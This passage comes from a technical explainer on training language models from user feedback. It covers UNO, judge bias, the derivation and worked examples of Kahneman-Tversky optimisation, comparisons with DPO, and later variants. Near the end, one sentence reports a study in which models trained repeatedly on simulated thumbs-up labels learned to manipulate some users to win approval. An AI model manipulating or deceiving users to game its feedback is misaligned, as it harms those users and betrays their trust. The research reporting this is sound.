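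The model then guesses the rules from the request alone. UNO measures how far the guesses are from the users' actual rules, and calls the average distance for a group its cognitive gap. A large gap could mean that users know something the model doesn't, or that their feedback is noise, and the model can't tell which. UNO therefore treats the groups differently:

- If the gap is small, UNO uses the pairs to train a small set of add-on weights that answer similar requests directly. It keeps them only if a judge prefers their answers to the original model's in more than 53% of comparisons.
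- If the gap is large, or the new weights fail that check, UNO trains a critic to predict the complaint. For the library comparison, the critic would read a draft and suggest a table, and the original model would revise the draft before the user saw it.

This is cautious, but it means that UNO changes the model's answers most directly where the model could already have predicted the complaint.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, UNO raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 74.4 to 77.1 on tasks with short requests and long answers. Training on all the pairs at once lowered the score to 70.4 with DPO and 70.0 with supervised fine-tuning, and UNO without grouping scored 71.0, so the selection and grouping mattered. UNO also did better than the other methods on real WildChat logs.

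The cognitive gap saved computing by cutting DPO training by more than half on three of the four types of task. It did not improve the final answers, because the later check also caught the groups on which direct training failed. The evidence that the gap can identify unreliable feedback is limited, because the analysis covered only 12 groups. Six of these ended up with a critic, and the gap had flagged four of the six in advance.

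### When a model grades data it helped to build

In WildFeedback, GPT-4 found and summarised the complaints, wrote the preferred answers in one version, and graded the trained models. If GPT-4 grades its own style more highly, models that imitate that style will score well even if users would see no improvement.

Shi and colleagues tried to make the grades reflect users' wishes by giving GPT-4 the summarised preferences as a checklist. With the checklist, GPT-4 preferred Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback to Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 50.8% of comparisons, up from 45.5% without it. But GPT-4 had also written the checklist, so any misreading of a complaint could affect both the training data and the grade. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones 57% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between people.

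A model may also fail to recognise improvements that it could not have made itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with planted errors that a small model had needed feedback to fix. Gemini 3 Flash, as judge, picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% when it also needed feedback. When the small model judged its own revisions, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for a stronger judge. A model that both builds and grades the data is therefore most likely to miss the improvements it needed the user's feedback to make. This could also mean the comparisons above understate the value of complaints.

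Meta used different models to produce the rewrites, filter them and grade the results. It also asked ten people to compare 50 answers each, and they preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the whole method improves answers, but not that the complaints contribute, because the participants didn't compare this model with the one trained without complaints.

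UNO uses one model to extract the rules, revise the answers and check the new weights. Its final scores depend less on that model, because MemoryBench relies partly on fixed measures such as accuracy and overlap with a reference text.

Judges' preference for long answers is another problem. After two rounds of DRIFT on the full data, the 14B model's answers on WildBench were 22% longer, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 36.7% to 45.3%. Its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 43.6% to 44.9%, below the 45.8% it had already reached after the warm-up on 491 pairs.

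## Kahneman-Tversky optimisation: training on single good or bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on the answer the user saw, marked good or bad, without needing a model to write a second answer for comparison. A thumbs-down or a pasted error message is enough to mark the answer bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the method on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses, though the theory probably explains only part of the method's success.

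### How people value gains and losses

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people who face risky choices often don't maximise their expected winnings. According to the theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or loss relative to a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices people made between gambles and certain sums:

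$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity. A gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5, but a gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9, less than double. The factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion by giving a \$100 loss a value of −129.5. Someone with these values who weighs heads and tails equally will risk \$100 on a coin toss only if the prize is at least about \$251. The exponent and the factor are both medians, and individuals vary.

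The full theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this part out because users see a model's answer but not the probabilities behind it.

### From money to log-ratios

KTO replaces the sum of money with the log-ratio $\rho(x,y)$, which measures how much more probable answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is under the policy than under the reference model. After training, good answers should have a high log-ratio and bad answers a low one.

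In DPO, the rejected answer's log-ratio already acts as a reference point for the preferred answer's. Ethayarajh and colleagues generalise this idea to a family they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\, v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive scaling factor, $v_{x,y}$ is a function that never decreases, and $Q$ is the distribution of answers that sets the reference point. The weights $a_{x,y}$ and the constant $C$ may depend on the data but not on the policy or the reference model. For DPO, $Q$ contains only the rejected answer, and $v$ is the logarithm of the logistic function. PPO-Clip, the loss used in much of RLHF, also fits the definition. The name is modelled on "hardware-aware" software, and the researchers don't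 claim that these losses fully capture human behaviour.

They compared two HALOs with two other methods on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the human-like structure caused the improvement.

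A simplified version of PPO was trained on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that a model could learn from single labels if the loss had the right shape. But the simplified PPO was sensitive to its settings, so the researchers designed a new loss.

They started from Tversky and Kahneman's formula and replaced its power curve, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function $\sigma$. This is also S-shaped, so its sensitivity diminishes on both sides of the reference point. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, replace the 2.25. The value of an answer is then

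$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the answer's label. Training minimises the loss by maximising the average value.

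The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers the policy would write to the prompt. An answer therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than it typically has for the policy's own answers.

This choice addresses the problem that stopped DPO from working with lone answers. The optimal policy's log-ratio is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The average log-ratio contains the same $\log Z(x)$, so subtracting it gives

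$$\rho(x,y) - z_0(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ cancels. If a prompt is so easy that every answer earns the same reward, every answer sits exactly at the reference point.

### Estimating the reference point from mismatched answers

To calculate $z_0$ exactly, developers would have to sample many new answers at every step of training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of $m$ examples and pairs each prompt with the next example's answer. The last prompt gets the first answer. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

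$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big)$$

Suppose a batch contains requests for a date parser, a poem, a recipe and a letter. KTO pairs each request with the reply to the next one, so the request for a date parser is paired with the poem, the request for a poem with the recipe, and so on. For each mismatched pair, it computes the log-ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The reference point is the average of these log-ratios, so if they are 3, −1, 4 and 2, it is 2. If they are 1, −3, −2 and 0, the average is −1 and KTO uses zero, because a true KL divergence is never negative.

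The correctly matched answers would be worse for this purpose. People often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so training gives them unusually high or low log-ratios.

The estimate is still biased, since the policy would almost never answer a request for code with a poem. Training may also make bad answers less probable after any prompt, which would make the estimate too low, while replacing negative averages with zero raises it. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that people's reference points are biased too, because people judge an answer against others they happen to remember. Even if that is true, the two biases may differ.

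KTO also uses a single estimate for the whole batch, although $Z(x)$ differs between prompts, so the cancellation above holds only approximately. Small batches make the estimate noisy. The documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time. Combining many small batches into one large update does not help, because each batch still has its own poor estimate.

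These errors have a limited effect because KTO treats the reference point $z_0$ as a fixed number when it calculates each update. The label alone determines the direction of the update, which raises the probability of a good answer and lowers that of a bad one, and $z_0$ affects only the size.

### A worked example

For one example, KTO changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\pm\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad u = \beta\big(\rho(x,y) - z_0\big)$$

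with a plus sign for a good answer and a minus sign for a bad one. The factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is largest at the reference point, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference point is 2 and both weights are 1. A good answer with a log-ratio of 5 is 3 above the reference point, so $u$ is 0.3. Its value is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, its loss is 0.426, and the factor is 0.244, close to the maximum. If its log-ratio is 60, then $u$ is 5.8, the value is 0.997 and the factor is only 0.003, so the example has almost no effect on training because the model has already learned it.

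Now suppose the user marked the same answers as bad. With a log-ratio of 5, the value is 0.426 and the loss is 0.574. The factor is still 0.244, but training now lowers the answer's probability. With a log-ratio of 60, the value is 0.003, and KTO barely corrects the policy even though it strongly favours an answer that the user disliked.

| Log-ratio | Value if good | Value if bad | Size factor (maximum 0.25) |
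|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.244 |
| 2 (the reference point) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.248 |
| −56 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

Long answers can reach the flat parts of the curve after fairly small changes to the model, because log-ratios add up over tokens. In an answer of 600 tokens, a 10% increase in the probability of each token gives a log-ratio of about 60, which makes the whole answer about $10^{26}$ times as probable.

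### Weighting unbalanced labels

Because logs contain far more complaints than praise, the complaints would dominate training if both kinds of label had the same weight. For $n_D$ good examples and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

A sample of 1,000 rounds from the Qwen Team's data would contain about 35 good examples and 200 bad ones. With $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 5.7 and 8.6.

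The researchers found this range by experiment, and the best value within it depended on the dataset. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three human-preference datasets, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face recommends staying between those two values. When the main aim is to avoid bad answers, such as toxic language, the researchers suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

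This rule does not correct for selection bias. In the earlier example with 40 positive labels and 80 negative ones, the KTO rule would give each positive label two to three times the weight of a negative one, but correcting for the response rates requires eight times. A developer who knows the response rates has to choose between a representative sample and the balance that worked best in these experiments.

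The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects results more than any other setting. The researchers found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate, and they suggest starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hugging Face advises most users to stay at or below $10^{-6}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the rate is too high, good answers can become less probable along with the bad ones.

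### KTO against DPO in the original experiments

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same Pythia and Llama models. They trained the models on public preference data, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. They then used GPT-4 to judge the trained models' answers against answers from the dataset.

When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning first, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without fine-tuning also made answers much longer, whereas KTO kept the average length about the same. Some of the models trained with DPO alone rambled or invented whole conversations.

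The researchers used DPO's usual learning rate for both methods, although they later found that KTO needs a higher one. The comparison may therefore understate KTO's advantage.

Since the good and bad examples came from pairs, KTO might still have benefited from seeing two answers to each prompt. To test this, the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama 7B, so most bad answers no longer had a better counterpart. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO.

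In a second test, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with several answers to each prompt, and kept only one answer per prompt for KTO. This removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The margins of error were nearly four points, so these differences could be due to chance. The gap was clearer with human judges, who preferred the model's answers 72.9% of the time for KTO on all the data and 62.1% for DPO.

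The largest reported gain was in mathematics. The researchers trained Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They also changed parts of the KTO loss to see which ones mattered:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
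| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, logarithm of the logistic function as the value | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line as the value | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, good examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good examples at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. It had almost no advantage in general knowledge (58.6 against 58.2) or programming (30.9 against 30.1), and it did worse at answering questions in several languages (31.2 against 36.5). The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

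The shape of the value function mattered more than the reference point. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the score by about four points on each test, and KTO still beat DPO on both. Using the logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does, lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points, bringing them close to DPO's. That function flattens out only for examples the model has already learned, so an example whose label strongly conflicts with the model's predictions keeps its full influence.

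When a straight line replaced the curve, the score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. This is probably because a straight line never flattens, so training can always lower the loss further by making bad answers even less probable.

### When ignoring extreme examples helps

The flat ends of the curve protect KTO from some mislabelled data. Suppose a user accidentally gives a thumbs-up to a date parser that crashes. If the model learns from thousands of other labels to avoid such code, the parser's log-ratio falls far below the reference point and the mistaken label loses its influence. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels, and mislabelled pairs are often among them.

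However, KTO can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn. If only a few users praise the right answer to a difficult problem, and the rest of the data makes that answer improbable, KTO will ignore the praise too. This can cause underfitting, where the model fails to learn patterns in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering $\beta$ and training for longer. With $\beta$ at 0.01, an answer with a log-ratio of 60 keeps 92% of the maximum size factor, instead of about 1%.

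The protection also depends on the other labels being right. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every example has the same size factor. As training proceeds, KTO ignores only the labels that conflict with what the model learns from the rest. The model would still learn from the mistaken thanks in Kongsilp's customer-service simulation, because those labels are consistent with each other.

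Another of the researchers' theorems covers users who contradict each other. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B. If $p$ is the majority's share, the policy that minimises the DPO loss has

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If B is 100 times as probable as A under the reference model, the trained model will still produce B more often, although most users prefer A. According to the theorem, a KTO update makes A more probable relative to B if the two weights are equal.

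This comparison is less favourable to KTO than it sounds, because it matches the end point of DPO's training with the direction of a single KTO step. DPO also moves towards A in this example, raising its odds from 1:100 to about 1:1.7, and stops there because its loss balances the majority against the minority. KTO's loss has no such balance and favours A until the updates fade, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The researchers acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make models' behaviour more uniform.

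They also point out that preferences don't show how good an answer is. If a user prefers one date parser to another, both may work or both may crash. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the preference unchanged but changes how much the user values each answer, so maximising the probability of the observed preferences doesn't necessarily maximise value to users. This may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4, but the experiments didn't test this.

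The researchers recommend KTO for feedback that already comes as single labels, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the data contain little noise and few contradictions.

### How much depends on the psychology

KTO keeps two features of prospect theory, the reference point and the flattening curve. It drops the theory's account of probability and, in practice, also drops loss aversion. The weights on good and bad examples are both 1 by default, and the recommended range gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. Halving the weight on good examples makes bad ones count twice as much as good ones, close to the 2.25 estimated for human loss aversion. In the experiment with Zephyr, this lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5.

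The gains and losses in KTO are also changes in a model's probabilities, which users never see. Tversky and Kahneman measured how people value money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people "almost certainly" judge text differently. The theory inspired a useful loss function, but the results don't show that users value answers the way the formula describes.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from single labels without any psychology. They treat the model as a classifier that tells good answers from bad ones, with $\beta\rho$ as its score. For a preferred answer with log-ratio $\rho_w$ and a rejected one with $\rho_l$,

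$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta\rho_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier, and each of its terms depends on only one answer. In the earlier example where the DPO loss fell to 0.49, the cross-entropy is 1.17. Reducing the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, so a model can learn something like preferences without comparing two answers.

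The proof doesn't apply directly to KTO, which uses the logistic function without the logarithm. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) makes the connection more directly by deriving KTO for a simple two-class classifier. It describes the result as "a prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression". Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

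The ablations similarly suggest that KTO's most valuable feature is that its loss has upper and lower limits, which prevent a few extreme examples from dominating training. Statisticians have long used bounded losses for this purpose. The researchers arrived at one through prospect theory, but they could also have done so out of concern about mislabelled data.

### Other comparisons with DPO

Neither KTO nor DPO performs consistently better in later experiments. When Jung and colleagues trained models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning by about half as much as DPO did.

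KTO did better than DPO when researchers developed Bathys, a pair of models that search the web to answer difficult questions. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained versions with each method and kept KTO because it gave stronger and more stable results. Their bad examples included wrong answers, failed tool calls and needless searches after the model had found enough evidence. The KTO version used single labelled attempts and the DPO version used pairs, so the two versions differed in how the data was prepared as well as in the loss.

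The choice of loss may also matter less than the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared KTO, DPO and three other methods when the test material differed from the preference data, for example news articles instead of Reddit posts. How they adapted the model to the new material often mattered more than the preference method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best summaries of news articles came from simply imitating a larger model's summaries.

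### Tests on feedback from conversations

Most of this evidence comes from preference data that researchers converted into single labels, which is easier to learn from than a real log. When both answers in a pair become examples, the good and bad sets contain the same prompts. But Jung and colleagues point out that in a log, an assistant that writes well and codes badly will collect praise for its writing and complaints about its code. KTO could then learn to avoid code in general, not just bad code.

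Even the test that discarded 90% of the good examples did so at random, so the remaining examples were still typical of good answers. Users don't choose at random which answers to praise. Splitting pairs into single good and bad labels also creates errors, because the rejected answer in a pair may be acceptable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their splitting method "naive" for this reason.

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried KTO on feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 8,448 answers that users had praised, then applied KTO, adding a reduced sample of answers that users had called wrong. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original Mistral in 78% of comparisons and the KTO model in 79%. The improvement was three points when measured with one reward model and four points with another.

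These gains are small, and the KTO model had also received extra training. Most of the improvement over the original model didn't require feedback, because fine-tuning on randomly chosen chats gave a 75% win rate.

KTO did worst of three training methods in a test with live users. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people played a game where they described abstract shapes and a model with eight billion parameters tried to select the right ones. After each round of about 330 games per system, the original model labelled the selections by reading what the player wrote next, and the researchers trained on those labels. The other two methods were a simple policy gradient and supervised fine-tuning on only the selections labelled good.

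Fine-tuning worked best, raising the share of games won from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The KTO versions came last in the three rounds that included every method. One of them deteriorated and began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". An attempted repair stopped the invalid commands but didn't restore its performance.

The researchers suspect that KTO struggles when applied repeatedly to the same model. In each round, they continued training the previous KTO model but restarted training for the other methods. KTO had done better this way in their pilot studies, but the approach may have allowed errors to build up. The policy gradient also did worse than fine-tuning, so learning from negative labels may be part of the difficulty. When there are many possible combinations of shapes, learning that one was wrong gives the model little information about which is right.

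Repeated training is sometimes more successful at raising the measured reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) applied KTO over several rounds to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate some of those users to win their approval. According to the paper, the main cause is the imperfect feedback, and other training methods would probably produce the same behaviour.

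## Variants of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

Several later methods keep KTO's one label per whole answer but change part of its loss: the curve that turns a log-ratio into a value, the reference point or the reference model. Others, such as Step-KTO and Span-KTO, label parts of an answer instead. Developers can also collect new answers during training instead of using a fixed log.

### Treating the label as a classification target

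Jung and colleagues turned their argument about classifiers into a training method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO). Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\rho-\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\rho)\big]$$

where $\delta$ plays the part of KTO's reference point. The logarithm gives BCO the same kind of curve as DPO. In the earlier worked example, a good answer with a log-ratio of −56 had a size factor of 0.003 under KTO. With the same reference point, BCO's factor is 0.997, so it keeps learning from good answers that the model finds difficult, but also from an accidental thumbs-up.

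When Ethayarajh and colleagues put this curve into KTO, Zephyr's scores fell by about ten points. However, they kept KTO's reference point, whereas BCO uses the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad answers:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\beta\rho] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\beta\rho]\big)$$

This shift brings the cross-entropy closer to the DPO loss. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two answers in a pair have log-ratios of −10 and −30. The DPO loss is 0.13. The cross-entropy is 1.36 without a shift and 0.63 with $\delta$ at −2, the midpoint of the log-ratios after multiplying by $\beta$. BCO doesn't use pairs, so it estimates the midpoint from a running average.

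Jung and colleagues also object that KTO's reference point can't fall below zero. If the reference model wrote the logged answers, their average log-ratio can't be positive, and it falls as the policy moves away from that model. Suppose the average is −20 and a good answer has a log-ratio of −40. KTO's size factor for that answer is 0.018 with the reference point at zero, but would be about six times as large if the reference point could match the average.

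On two preference datasets, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. For all four Llama and Qwen models tested, BCO did better than both KTO and DPO on HelpSteer2, a dataset where each answer has a helpfulness score. The researchers counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. This labelling may have helped BCO, because when both answers were poor, DPO still trained the model to prefer one. The labels resemble user ratings, but every prompt had two answers, unlike in a user log.

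An earlier version of the paper also addressed the assistant that collects praise for its writing and complaints about its code. A classifier reads only the prompt and estimates how likely a good or bad label is. Each bad example then receives the weight

$$\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}$$

If coding requests drew 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, each coding complaint would count as a quarter of an example. If writing requests drew the opposite, each writing complaint would count as four examples. The good and bad examples then contain the same mix of requests, so the model is less likely to learn to avoid code altogether. With a small model and simulated feedback, the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% for plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the weights and 16.2% with both.

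### Learning a baseline for each prompt

KTO and BCO apply one reference point to many prompts, although $Z(x)$ differs between them. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, instead trained a second network to estimate a baseline $V(x)$ for each prompt. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\rho(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

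This comes from the same equation as DPO, in which the reward equals $\beta\rho + \beta\log Z(x)$ for the best policy. The second network learns the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term that DPO cancels.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad ones earn 0. The reference model answers an easy prompt well 90% of the time and a hard prompt well 10% of the time. DRO then aims for these changes in probability:

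| Prompt | Baseline $V(x)$ | Each good answer | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93 | 1.07 times as probable | 0.39 times as probable |
| Hard | 0.16 | 2.32 times as probable | 0.85 times as probable |

A thumbs-up therefore has a much larger effect on the hard prompt. DRO also raises the probability of a good answer only up to a target and lowers it again if it goes past, whereas a good label in KTO can only raise the probability.

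In ordinary on-policy training, subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. But Richemond and colleagues show that when training on logged answers from another model, a wrong baseline biases the result. In their experiments, replacing the separate baselines with one value per batch lowered the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%.

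A judge model preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% for one with three billion. The comparison favoured DRO because it received numerical scores, while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. Some prompts also had several answers, which makes a baseline easier to learn. In a log with one answer per prompt, DRO's second network would have to estimate the baseline from similar requests. DRO's squared error also has no upper limit, so a wrong label could have a large effect.

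### One fixed log or repeated rounds

With a fixed log, developers train on old answers whose labels never change. Suppose training stops an assistant from writing date parsers that crash, but its new parsers ignore time zones. The old log may contain no complaints about time zones. If developers train in repeated rounds instead, each new model writes new answers, someone labels them, and training continues on those. For a product, this means releasing each version and waiting for users to react, as Cursor does with Composer.

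*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), co-written by KTO's first author, Ethayarajh, compared KTO on newly generated answers with KTO on fixed data, using Llama 3 8B. In each round, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst, and KTO trained on them as separate good and bad examples. The updated model then became the reference model for the next round. After 12 rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.5%, compared with 17.4% after training on a similar amount of fixed data.

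This is encouraging, but real users rarely provide such convenient labels. Liu and colleagues found that choosing the best and worst answers to each prompt worked better than labelling answers good or bad by a fixed score, but users who see only one answer can't make that choice. Repeated KTO can also go wrong, as the earlier tests with live players and simulated users showed.

### Humanline: moving the reference model

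Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to get the benefit of new answers from a fixed dataset. Their "humanline" versions of KTO, DPO and other losses make two changes:

1. Every $k$ steps, they copy the policy into the reference model just before updating the policy. The reference model is then a recent version of the policy instead of the original model.
2. They limit each token's contribution to the log-ratio, $\rho_t$, to between −1.5 and 1.5 before calculating the loss:

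$$\rho_{\text{clip}}(x,y) = \sum_t \min\big(1.5,\, \max(-1.5,\, \rho_t)\big)$$

A token stops affecting the update once its probability is more than about 4.5 times the reference model's, or less than about 0.22 times.

The idea comes from prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, which KTO left out. Liu and colleagues prove that the clipping in two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, is a special case of a sampling rule based on this theory. (GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.) However, they assume that people misjudge the probability of text in the same way as the probability of winning money.

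These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training data and loss | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 17.4% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Fixed answers, humanline | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| New answers each round | 22.5% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| New answers each round, humanline | 22.8% | 26.8% | 26.1% |

Humanline almost closed the gap between training on fixed answers and training on new ones. Humanline GRPO on fixed data took about twice as long as ordinary GRPO on the same data, while generating new answers took over 12 times as long. For KTO, though, the result depends on the adjustment for length. Humanline raised KTO's raw win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for new answers, because the humanline model wrote shorter answers. On another set of fixed answers, its raw win rate reached 20.3%.

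Updating the reference model produced most of the gain, though the clipping was also necessary. The results are therefore weak evidence for the theory about misjudged probabilities, since a more recent reference model could help for other reasons. Updating the reference model may also weaken KTO's protection against mislabelled data. That protection depends on large log-ratios, and each new copy of the policy brings them back towards zero. In a mathematics experiment using GRPO, copying the policy at every step made training collapse, so the copies had to be 12 to 24 steps apart.

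Liu and colleagues also found that humanline worked poorly on fixed data if the starting model assigned the answers a low probability. When they trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with humanline DPO, it reached 67.5% with answers from a smaller Gemma model, 66.5% with new answers and only 56.3% with answers from Llama. Before training on an old log, a company could check the probability its model assigns to the answers. Answers from an earlier version of its own assistant seem more likely to be suitable.

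### Extending KTO to images

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to diffusion models, which create images by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. Calculating the probability of a finished image would require adding up every possible path from noise to image. Diffusion-KTO instead applies the loss to one randomly chosen step at a time, maximising

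$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[U\Big(w\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\Big)\Big)\bigg]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly finished image, $w$ is 1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference point. The label still applies to the whole image, so every step shares it.

KTO's S-shaped curve worked best of the three shapes tried for the value function $U$. In a small simulation, a curve like DPO's pushed the model so far from bad examples that it also missed the region containing the good ones. This supports the earlier finding that KTO benefits from flattening at both ends.

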